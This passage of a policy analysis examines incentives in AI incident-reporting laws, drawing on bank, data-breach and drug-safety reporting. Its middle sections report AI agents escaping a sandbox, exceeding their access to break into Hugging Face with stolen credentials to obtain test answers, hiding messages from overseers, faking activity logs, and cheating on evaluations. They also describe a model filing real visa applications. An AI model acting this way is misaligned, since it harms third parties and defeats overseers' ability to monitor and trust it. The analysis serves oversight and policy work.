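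The formula also treats the company as a single decision-maker. At Uber, a small group made the choice, and Sullivan did not tell the company's general counsel. An executive responsible for a failure may lose their job by reporting it, and may have moved to another company by the time anyone discovers it. Personal criminal liability can change that incentive, but prosecutions are rare. Sullivan's lawyers, quoted in MLex's *Former Uber security officer asks US appeals court to revisit conviction* (2025), said the government had never before prosecuted an individual over a company's handling of a cybersecurity incident. The civil penalties in the three state AI laws apply to developers, not to their executives.

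According to Angelucci and Han, schemes that reduce penalties for companies that report often protect the employees involved as well, but schemes for employees who report their own misconduct are rare. An employee who helped cause an incident may therefore have to rely on the company to report it first.

Concern for reputation can encourage either disclosure or concealment. A developer that depends on the trust of governments and large customers could lose years of business if it hid a serious incident, which raises *H* far above the cost of any one lawsuit. But a developer that is raising money or competing for a contract may care much more about the next three months, and may gain a great deal by delaying bad news that long.

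Some companies also disclose incidents without any legal duty, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. The formula predicts that a company facing no fine and a modest chance of exposure will do this only if reporting does it very little harm or brings a benefit, such as giving the first account of events or looking more trustworthy than competitors. These disclosures show that reporting is sometimes the better choice, but outsiders cannot compare them with any incidents the same companies kept secret.

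## Triggers that reward not looking or not classifying

A company has to choose between reporting and hiding an incident only once it knows the incident is reportable. Before that, someone must notice a problem, investigate it, record the findings and decide whether it fits the legal definition. If the duty to report depends on what the company has found, the company can often avoid it by stopping at one of these steps. A difficult case for the AI laws arose in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems and California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it.

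### How ignorance can postpone or prevent a duty

California's 15-day deadline runs from the day a developer discovers a critical safety incident, so the time before anyone notices, which can be long, does not count. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained of a roughly two-month delay. A false tip is not a critical safety incident, but if it had been one, Anthropic would probably have met California's deadline. For a developer that never checked what its models were sending, the deadline would not have started.

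The reasonable-belief standard in New York and Illinois stops a company from withholding strong evidence, but it doesn't require the company to collect any. The EU's rule for high-risk systems leaves a similar gap at the investigation stage. A provider must report sooner once it sees a likely causal link, so it could try to gain time by not looking into the cause, although the final deadline still runs from when it becomes aware of the incident. Honest providers don't need the extra time because, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes, the Act lets them send an incomplete first report and finish it later.

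A duty tied to a company's own risk assessment has the same weakness. Arnold and Llerena warn that if the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company has a reason to skip it or do it badly. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 lets developers design their own risk management practices and relies on government bodies to verify the results.

A definition with several contested conditions rewards narrow classification even when a company has investigated. Suppose a company's lawyer thinks each of three conditions is 60% likely to be met. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all three are met is 0.6³, or about 22%. The lawyer can honestly advise that no report is due, although each condition is probably met. The lawyer would need to be about 80% sure of each condition before a report was more likely due than not. Real conditions overlap, which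 raises the combined chance, but the company still has little reason to resolve its doubts. Arnold and Llerena object that such a test makes companies decide whether an event was deceptive or dangerous before they report it, when officials want reports in order to find that out.

The incentive not to investigate is inferred from how the laws work and Arlen's argument that companies may avoid monitoring when it exposes them to liability. Nobody has shown that an AI developer skipped an investigation to avoid having to report.

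### The break-in at Hugging Face

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct route to the internet, whose only outside connection was to an internal service that fetched software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in, partly by using stolen credentials.

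| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents start using the package service to leave one another messages, and OpenAI detects irregular activity |
| Early July | Agents compromise the package service and cause an outage |
| By mid-July | Agents leave the sandbox and break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent has breached its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
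| 10 August | California officials tell legislators that the event did not meet the reporting threshold |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and outside investigators publish theirs |

Hugging Face, the victim, counted more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the attack days before OpenAI, the developer, connected the attack to its own test.

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents' messages in May and the outage in July. It also concludes that the guardrails OpenAI uses on its public products would have detected the break-in as unsafe. OpenAI had not applied those guardrails to a test of its most capable model. This is evidence of a gap in monitoring, not of a plan to stay ignorant. California's reporting trigger is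 so narrow that messages between agents would hardly have been reportable, so OpenAI had little legal reason either to ignore them or to pursue them.

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated with OpenAI's permission. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that they found a "swarm" of agents. About 1,200 had found the hidden message board and 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had seen irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem. OpenAI published its own account of the earlier events, but no one has independently established what its staff knew in May and why testing continued.

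### Why California did not require a report

Three of the four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm, and nobody died or was injured. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that the harm requirement was deliberate. Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

That left the fourth category, which covers a model that deceives its developer. Arnold and Llerena examined it in July and thought each condition was arguable, but the event might well not meet all of them.

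To meet the **deception** condition, the model must use "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI's models had bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But Arnold and Llerena could not tell from the public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide this, and they noted that deception is hard to define if it depends on an AI agent's intentions. The METR findings published in August make the condition much easier to meet. According to Mission Local, agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. A faked log can mislead whoever monitors it, whatever the model's intentions.

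Deception counts only if it occurs outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads this exception as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena lean the other way, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks in a controlled environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better, since "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer. But the exception also gives companies an incentive to describe their tests broadly, as searches for any kind of misconduct, so that they can later argue they were testing for whatever misconduct occurred.

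The incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, because a break-in with limited financial damage is far less severe than the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage in the law's definition. A regulator could answer that the definition also expressly covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's models did both. But almost every improvement in a model's abilities increases risk in some sense, as Arnold and Llerena point out, so a loose reading could make the condition meaningless. The clause also doesn't specify a baseline for the increase. If the baseline is what the developer already knew, a company that had seen similar behaviour before could argue that the latest case demonstrated nothing new.

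At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the event "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether this incident was reportable. Snow spoke 16 days before the finding about faked logs became public. That finding strengthens the case that reporting was required, though the incident may still not meet the condition on catastrophic risk.

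The case also shows how uncertain the date of "discovery" can be. If OpenAI discovered a critical safety incident on 21 July, when it said its models were responsible, a report was due by 5 August. If discovery came only when it found evidence of deception, the deadline was later, and outsiders don't know when that was. OpenAI's understanding also changed over the summer. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company says it first saw the event mainly as a security issue and only later understood that it was driven by misaligned models, meaning models that pursued their task in ways OpenAI did not want. The change appears honest, but a company that stops at its first label may never trigger the reporting deadline, because under SB 53 a "security issue" without injuries is usually not reportable, while a model deceiving its developer may be.

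Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Under such a narrow definition, an absence of reports could mean that nothing reportable happened, nobody looked, or companies classified events as something else. California's Attorney General has since announced an investigation into the hack. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024. But an executive order cannot change the definition in the statute.

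### The same incident under European law

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). By late November, the European Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that it did, but that developers may not have to report future incidents because the law is uncertain on two points.

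One trigger is the severity of the harm. Fischer and Presta note that the attack arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. The voluntary Code of Practice also covers major breaches, and AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists cyberattacks among its examples. A developer that follows the Code would therefore report a break-in like this one, but a developer that relies on the Act alone could argue that it doesn't have to.

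The other question is whether the Act covers a model that nobody outside the company can use. Zhang (2026), on the Chinese site Huxiu, sees a gap because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and a "provider" is a company that places a model on the market. On this reading, the duty to report serious incidents does not begin until release. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. In the Hugging Face case, one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not restricted to internal research. If the internal research model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that the Act did not apply.

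If Zhang is right, a developer can avoid the reporting duty by keeping a model officially in research while its own staff use it heavily. That would exempt the models that are most capable and often have the fewest safeguards.

A later case suggests that the uncertainty already affects what companies file. *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had submitted no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv describes this as a failure to follow the rules, but also says the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI may therefore have either broken the law or classified the incident correctly.

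### What voluntary disclosure shows about incentives

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic reported four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In October, Anthropic disclosed the false police tip and another incident, which Hoefer describes. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, where it filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

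These disclosures are evidence that a company may report embarrassing events when no statute clearly requires it. The visa case is fairly strong evidence, because the State Department might never have worked out that an AI model had sent the forms. OpenAI's disclosure in July is weaker evidence, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and many people wanted to know who was behind it. The chance of exposure was therefore high, and in the report-or-hide model that makes disclosure the cheaper choice even for a company that cares only about money.

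Other cases show how much disclosure timing varies when companies set it themselves. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. When Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Mission Local reports that Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed case from May, in which agents hijacked a German website. Outsiders can't tell from a late or missing disclosure whether a company hid an incident or failed to notice it.

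A company's silence is even harder to interpret. In July, KQED listed Google DeepMind and Meta among the developers that had revealed no similar events, and warned that this did not mean none had happened. Meta disclosed a breakout within days, and Google's became public later. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that cooperate less, so a developer with poor monitoring can look safer than one that searches carefully and publishes what it finds.

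### Two proposals for a wider trigger

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

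The monitoring duty is the most useful part, because a developer could no longer avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. But OpenAI defines the incidents narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" helps by covering some events before any harm occurs, but the definition would still exclude most failures that stay inside the developer's own network. It also fits the incident OpenAI had just experienced much better than the strange events Anthropic disclosed two months later.

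In October 2026, the NSA, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, issued voluntary guidance on handling a wider range of incidents while developers train and test AI agents. In Hoefer's account, a control incident occurs when an agent takes a significant action that nobody told it to take and thereby weakens the limits or oversight its operator set. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

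The table gives a judgement of how each trigger would apply to four known events.

| Event | SB 53's deception category | OpenAI's proposal | Federal guidance (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' messages to one another in May | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | Incident or near miss |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Not reportable, according to state officials | Reportable | Incident |
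| Visa applications on a live website | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | Probably an incident |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | Not reportable | Not reportable | Depends on whether the model got past a control |

The federal definition also leaves some room for narrow classification. An event is not primarily a control incident if an adversary's instructions caused the agent's actions, for example through a prompt injection (commands hidden in material the agent reads). The distinction is sensible, because a manipulated agent poses a different problem from one that breaks its limits unprompted. But it would give a company with an awkward incident a reason to look hard for an outside cause and stop investigating once it found a plausible one.

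### What near-miss reporting costs

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses. Companies could then no longer avoid reporting by arguing that no harm had occurred. Under such a rule, officials might have received the May messages two months before the break-in. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

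Near-miss reporting is difficult because AI models misbehave in small ways all the time. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If each attempt counted as a near miss, developers would have to report a routine part of their work. A law would also have to specify how to count near misses. The 1,200 agents that found the message board could count as one near miss or 1,200. At California's maximum of $1 million per violation, a developer that failed to report them could in theory be fined either $1 million or $1.2 billion. Sidhu and colleagues add that a wider scope burdens authorities as well as companies, especially if officials must read each report themselves.

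A wider reporting trigger can also discourage companies from investigating alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that investigating an alarm costs a company $50,000 and leads to improvements worth $200,000 on average. Each report costs $2 million in staff time, legal advice and risk. If 1% of alarms turn out to be reportable, investigating one adds an average of $20,000 in reporting costs, and the company still gains $130,000. If a wider trigger makes 20% of alarms reportable, the average reporting cost rises to $400,000, and the company loses $250,000. It will then investigate voluntarily only if a report costs less than $750,000.

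A legislature that widens the trigger therefore has to make reporting easier or require companies to investigate. Arnold and Llerena favour light reporting requirements for a wide class of events and heavier ones for the worst. They would let companies combine and anonymise some reports, and submit others periodically. For an incident such as the break-in at Hugging Face, a developer could send a simple notice first and the details once it had dealt with the problem. But officials would learn less at first, and combined, anonymised reports might conceal one developer's repeated failures.

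### What reporting on internal models costs

GovAI wants reports on incidents during training, testing and internal use, as do Arnold and Llerena. SB 53 has no blanket exemption for internal models, since its form includes a question about whether an incident was associated with internal use. The obstacle to such reports in California is the law's definition of an incident, though in Europe it may be the model's status. Removing both obstacles would give officials some information about systems that developers use long before the public can.

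If every test result were reportable, the most careful testers would look worst, because a developer that removes safeguards and tries hard to provoke bad behaviour will see more of it than one that runs a few easy tests. The easiest way to avoid reports would be to test less. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for assessments, so that a developer cannot avoid reports by doing fewer. An exception for behaviour that a test was meant to provoke also makes sense, because that behaviour shows the test is working. The exception should end when the model leaves the test environment, for example to hack Hugging Face instead of a practice target.

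Reports on unreleased models also contain commercial secrets and sometimes information relevant to national security. In response, California's late amendments kept developers' internal risk assessments out of public view and had confidential summaries sent to the state. Arnold and Llerena accept the need for confidentiality but criticise state laws that limit officials' ability to share this information, because the federal government may be best able to act on it.

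### What monitoring and record-keeping duties cost

If the law specified what developers must monitor and preserve, they could no longer use ignorance as a defence. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must keep and requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Investigators would then get their mandate from the law, so a company could not exclude the weeks or questions that mattered most. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to identify which developer's agent did something. Hugging Face knew on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but the public learned whose agent it was only five days later. If victims could identify the developer themselves, concealment would be less likely to succeed.

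The EU already has part of such a duty. Article 55, as act legal quotes it, requires providers to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents. But companies may not know at the start which incidents will prove serious, and the European Commission's draft guidelines of 23 September 2025 confirm that the Act imposes no duty to report less serious ones. The voluntary federal guidance goes further and recommends that developers preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to alter, reconstruct what agents did and find the root cause.

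Logs of this kind are expensive to keep and to read. Sidhu and colleagues warn that heavy monitoring produces many alerts that people must check, which may overwhelm staff. Recording how customers use a model also threatens their privacy, because attackers can sometimes recover identities from data that a company has disguised. Agents that fake their own logs, as some of OpenAI's did, can mislead investigators unless the company stores records where the agents cannot reach them.

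Good records also increase a developer's legal exposure. Hoefer notes that a plaintiff or prosecutor can use a candid report to show what the company knew and when. A developer with complete logs from May to July could find it much harder to defend its decision to continue testing than one that had kept almost no records. Unless the law also penalises missing records, the developer with almost none would be better off.

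## Too many reports, and reports made in bad faith

An authority can also miss an incident because the report gets lost among thousands of others. Some of these come from defensive reporting, in which companies file needless reports to avoid being punished for failing to file a required one. Publicity and lawsuits can also increase the number of reports, and where anyone may file, people can file dishonest ones. Nobody has documented these problems under an AI reporting law, so the evidence comes from older reporting systems.

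### The "crying wolf" model

Banks in the United States must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect a customer of laundering money. The government can fine a bank for missing a case, but does not fine one for reporting an innocent customer. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, built the first formal model of the effects of this imbalance.

In the model, a bank can pay to examine a transaction. It then gets a high or low signal, which usually indicates correctly whether the transaction is money laundering. The bank decides whether to file a report, and the government decides how hard to investigate. The government knows only whether the bank filed, because a short report cannot convey everything that made the bank more or less suspicious.

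In an invented example, 100 of every 1,000 transactions are laundering and the signal is right 80% of the time. The signal is then high for 80 of the laundering transactions and 180 of the 900 legitimate ones. If the bank reports only those 260, about 31% of its reports concern real laundering. The other 740 transactions include 20 cases of laundering, or 2.7%.

The bank must decide whether to report those 740 as well. Let *c* be the cost of filing a report, *b* the chance that a low-signal transaction is laundering after all, *i* the chance that the government uncovers laundering nobody reported, and *F* the fine. Filing is cheaper than staying silent if

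*c* < *b* × *i* × *F*.

If a report costs $100 and the government uncovers 5% of unreported laundering, the bank will report every transaction once the fine exceeds $74,000. A fine can also be too low. If examining a transaction costs $50, the bank will examine transactions and report the suspicious ones only if the fine is at least $19,000.

| Fine | What the bank does | Reports per 1,000 transactions | Share that are laundering | Laundering cases prosecuted, out of 100 |
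|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Examines nothing | 0 | – | 18 or 19 |
| $19,000 to $74,000 | Reports high signals | 260 | 31% | 46 or 47 |
| Above $74,000 | Reports everything | 1,000 | 10% | 18 or 19 |

With the middle fine, the government can concentrate on the 260 reported transactions. If the bank reports all 1,000, the government has to guess which ones to focus on, and it prosecutes no more launderers than if banks reported nothing. Society is then worse off than with no fine, because the bank has paid for 1,000 examinations and 1,000 reports.

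The model also implies that the fine for failing to report should fall as the offence becomes more harmful. The government investigates serious offences harder, which already makes a bank more afraid of missing one. Adding a higher fine can push the bank into reporting everything. Takáts therefore thinks the USA PATRIOT Act, which toughened the rules after 11 September 2001, may have backfired. He proposes lower fines and a fee for each report, so that banks pay something towards the harm they do by diluting the information.

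California's AI law is unlikely to produce this behaviour. Take the doubtful event discussed earlier, which had about a 22% chance of meeting the legal definition, and assume that reporting it costs $2 million and that a hidden incident has a 20% chance of coming out. California's maximum penalty of $1 million then adds only $44,000 to the expected cost of staying silent, far less than the cost of reporting. The $300 million EU maximum from the earlier examples adds $13.2 million, so a developer facing it would report to be safe. If the developer expected a fine of $30 million instead, staying silent would add only $1.3 million in expected penalties, and it would probably not report.

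The model also fits AI imperfectly. Banks file millions of short forms, whereas only a handful of frontier developers file reports, so officials can read every one and telephone the sender. The danger of too many reports will be greater under the EU's rules for high-risk systems, which will cover many more companies and a much wider range of harms.

### What happened to bank reports

Takáts compared the model with American data. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, began fining banks for neglecting them in 2002. Its fines rose from $0.1 million that year to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained that institutions were filing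 "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

The pattern fits the model but does not prove it. Prosecutors may have shifted their attention to terrorism cases after 2001, and nobody can measure how much money laundering took place. The data also lack a comparison group of banks that faced lower fines.

Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that supervisors inspected in 2012 and 2013 with similar banks that were not inspected. Inspected banks filed about 18% more reports afterwards, mainly where the supervisors followed up with a reprimand or a sanction. The Italian authority that receives the reports rates the value of each one. By its ratings, the numbers of good and poor reports rose to a similar extent, and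 the share of good ones did not change significantly.

The share of reports that the banks themselves labelled high-risk rose by about seven percentage points, but the authority's ratings did not confirm this improvement. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have tried harder, or may have wanted to look as if they had. Supervisors do not choose banks at random, and matching can correct for this only partly. Still, the study is good evidence that moderate pressure can produce more useful reports. This is consistent with Takáts's model, which predicts trouble only when fines exceed a certain level.

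FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million American suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Investigators do use them. Suspicious activity reports or routine reports of large cash transactions were linked to 38.8% of the FBI's active investigations into complex financial crime. At the tax authority's criminal division, 11.7% of new investigations began with a bank's filing, usually a suspicious activity report.

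These figures count the investigations that benefited from reports, so they don't show how many of the reports were useful. *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track this, so FinCEN cannot tell banks which reports helped. GAO later found that agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open only about 5.4% of the routine cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023, which banks file whether or not they suspect anything.

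Cutting the number of reports is hard because nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. Doubling the dollar thresholds would have removed 21% of suspicious activity reports in 2018, according to GAO, but law enforcement agencies feared losing intelligence. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed judging banks by whether they supply "highly useful" information instead of by technical compliance. JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* reports that Treasury officials conceded the existing system too often measures success by volume. The overhaul was still a proposal in late October, when Haque's *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (2026) described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

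California could have the same lack of feedback under SB 53, because the law does not require the Office of Emergency Services to tell a developer whether a report was useful.

### Data breaches and cyberattacks

Since May 2018, the GDPR has required organisations to report any personal data breach unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Regulators can fine an organisation up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover for failing to report, while an unnecessary report costs it very little.

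In September 2018, the deputy commissioner of the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, said that its breach line was taking about 500 calls a week. Roughly a third came from organisations that decided, after talking to the regulator's staff, that they did not need to report. Some organisations were over-reporting to appear transparent, or because they thought the law required them to report everything. *GDPR: One year on* (2019) records about 14,000 breach reports to the regulator in the GDPR's first year, up from about 3,300 in the year from April 2017. Only about 17.5% of the cases the regulator closed required the organisation to take any action.

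The remaining 82.5% were not all needless, because an organisation may have to report a breach it has already contained, even when the regulator has nothing to add. The telephone calls are better evidence of over-reporting. They also suggest an easy remedy, since a short conversation stopped many of them from becoming reports. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a stronger remedy, under which organisations would report to the authority only breaches likely to create a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72.

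Over-reporting under the SEC's cyber rule involved far fewer filings. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, many companies filed under Item 1.05 in the rule's first five months while stating they had not yet decided whether the incident was material. Another firm, Greenberg Traurig, attributed this partly to confusion and partly to fear of being blamed for reporting late.

On 21 May 2024, Erik Gerding, then director of the SEC's corporation finance division, asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for material incidents and to put voluntary disclosures under another heading, such as Item 8.01. NYU's *SEC Staff Provides Guidance on Cyber Form 8-K Reporting* explains that investors might confuse minor incidents with serious ones if companies filed everything under Item 1.05. Debevoise (2025) notes that SEC staff also sent comment letters to several companies that had used Item 1.05.

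Companies changed their behaviour quickly. *Cyber Disclosure* (2025), a post on a site for corporate lawyers, reports that by February 2025, 28 companies had used Item 8.01 since the statement, while 26 had used Item 1.05 since the rule began. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki's (2026) account of a later count, most incidents that companies reported voluntarily never turned out to be material.

The few dozen filings caused confusion because their heading was meant to show investors that an incident was serious, not because there were too many to read. The SEC could fix that by offering a second heading, but the change did not make the filings more informative. Bloomberg Law's *2024’s SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found that companies reported quickly but gave little more than the minimum detail. An AI developer that files early and vaguely to protect itself would be following the same pattern.

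### Lawsuits and publicity in medicine safety

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected side effects in its Adverse Event Reporting System. Most side effects are never reported to it. News stories or lawsuits may prompt the reports that it does receive, a pattern specialists call stimulated reporting.

Lawyers sent most of the reports the FDA received linking the acne drug isotretinoin to inflammatory bowel disease, which many patients blamed on the drug in court. *Alleged isotretinoin-associated inflammatory bowel disease* (Stobaugh, Deepak and Ehrenpreis, 2013) found that lawyers sent 1,944 of the 2,214 such reports from 2003 to 2011, or 87.8%, compared with 3.6% of reports across all drugs.

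These reports could have been true, since a client may well have taken the drug and later fallen ill. Manufacturers also have to pass on cases they learn about through litigation. But the lawyers had looked for people with one particular disease, so their reports could not show whether it was unusually common among users. Later controlled studies mostly found no increase in risk.

Such reports can distort the FDA's search for safety signals, which are signs that a drug may cause a particular reaction. A common method divides the share of a drug's reports that mention a reaction by the share for other drugs. A ratio of 2 or more, along with other criteria, usually counts as a signal. Take an imaginary drug with 1,000 reports:

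| Reaction | Share for other drugs | Share for this drug | Ratio | Share after lawyers add 200 bowel disease reports | New ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel disease | 1% | 2% (20 reports) | 2.0 | 18.3% (220 of 1,200) | 18.3 |
| Liver damage | 2% | 4% (40 reports) | 2.0 | 3.3% (40 of 1,200) | 1.7 |

The lawsuit makes the bowel disease signal nine times as strong. It also pushes the liver damage signal below the threshold, although the number of patients with liver damage has not changed. Many reports about one danger can therefore hide another. An analyst can check for this by recalculating without the lawyers' reports, but only if the database records who sent each one.

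Publicity has less consistent effects. In *Stimulated reporting*, Hoffman and colleagues (2014) compared changes in reporting for 100 drugs after FDA safety alerts with changes after sham alerts, dates on which nothing had happened. In the short term, reports rose after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham ones. Reports surged for a few drugs, but an official warning usually made little difference.

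News coverage can increase reporting much more. In 2007, the manufacturer of a thyroid medicine sold in New Zealand changed its inactive ingredients but kept the active ingredient the same. *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009) found that the monitoring centre received more than 1,400 reports about the medicine in the next 18 months, compared with 14 in the previous 30 years. AI incidents also attract press attention, so a burst of reports after a famous failure will be weak evidence that failures have become more common.

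### Why a count is not a rate

Counts of reports can be badly misleading, as they were for dabigatran, a blood thinner approved in the United States in 2010. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices found 3,781 reports of serious harm from dabigatran in the FDA's data for 2011, compared with 1,106 for warfarin, an older and far more widely used alternative. The FDA then checked insurance and medical records, which also included patients who took each drug without trouble. Among new users, serious bleeding in the gut or skull was about twice as common with warfarin as with dabigatran. Doctors were probably more likely to report bleeding from a new drug than from one whose dangers they had known for decades.

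The number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = amount of use × harm per use × chance that someone reports the harm.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that reports of AI harm can increase even as a model becomes safer. Suppose that use of a model doubles in a year, the model becomes half as harmful per use, and press attention makes people three times as likely to report harm. Reports will then triple.

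Their own data include an extreme case. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The entries for 2024 described two cases, and those for 2025 described between 10,014 and 110,025. The 2025 figure came from only 12 entries. Most of the increase probably came from a few entries that each summarised many conversations, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. A company that publishes such a figure can make the whole industry's record look thousands of times worse.

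Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating use and harm separately and then comparing their trends. A trend is more reliable than a total if the reporting bias stays the same from year to year. They recommend giving no answer when experts cannot narrow an estimate to within a factor of 100. The method depends on usage data, which developers mostly keep private, and SB 53 does not require California's yearly summary to cover usage. If the summary due in 2027 shows two incidents and the next one shows six, readers will not be able to tell whether AI has become more dangerous.

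### False reports through an open channel

Members of the public can file reports through California's channel, but the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to read them. The Legislature set no penalty for a member of the public who files a false report, and it gave developers no right to see or answer reports about themselves.

A company could file a report accusing a rival that was negotiating a government contract, hoping that the Office would pass it to the agency concerned. An extortionist could file a complaint and show the victim the receipt, as ALPHV did with MeridianLink. The lawyers who described AI-written legal threats to Insurance Business have also seen criminals threaten to publish fabricated internal documents. Such documents could make a false report look convincing. A developer with something to hide could flood the channel with reports so that a genuine one about the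 developer went unread.

A campaigner can distort the record without lying. In 2015 a single household made 6,852 of the 8,760 noise complaints to Washington's Reagan National Airport. The aircraft were real, but the total reflected one resident's persistence more than noise in the city.

The best evidence of deliberate flooding comes from a public consultation. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing its net neutrality rules and received more than 22 million. New York's Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that generated 8.5 million of them, many in the names of people who had not agreed to it. A 19-year-old student who opposed repeal had submitted another 7.7 million using automated software. All this happened before modern language models made it easy to word every submission differently.

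A false report to California would do less direct damage than these examples might suggest. It would not start a deadline under SB 53 unless it led the developer to discover a real incident, and it would be exempt from public records requests. The greater harm would be the time officials lose reviewing false reports. Suppose the Office receives 1,000 public reports a year, of which 10 are genuine, and uses a filter that keeps 90% of genuine reports and 5% of false ones. About 59 reports remain, 9 of them genuine. At two hours each, one reviewer can finish them in three weeks. If automated systems raise the total to 100,000 without adding genuine reports, the same filter leaves about 5,000, of which 9 are still genuine. Reviewing those would take 10,000 hours, or five or six full-time staff for a year.

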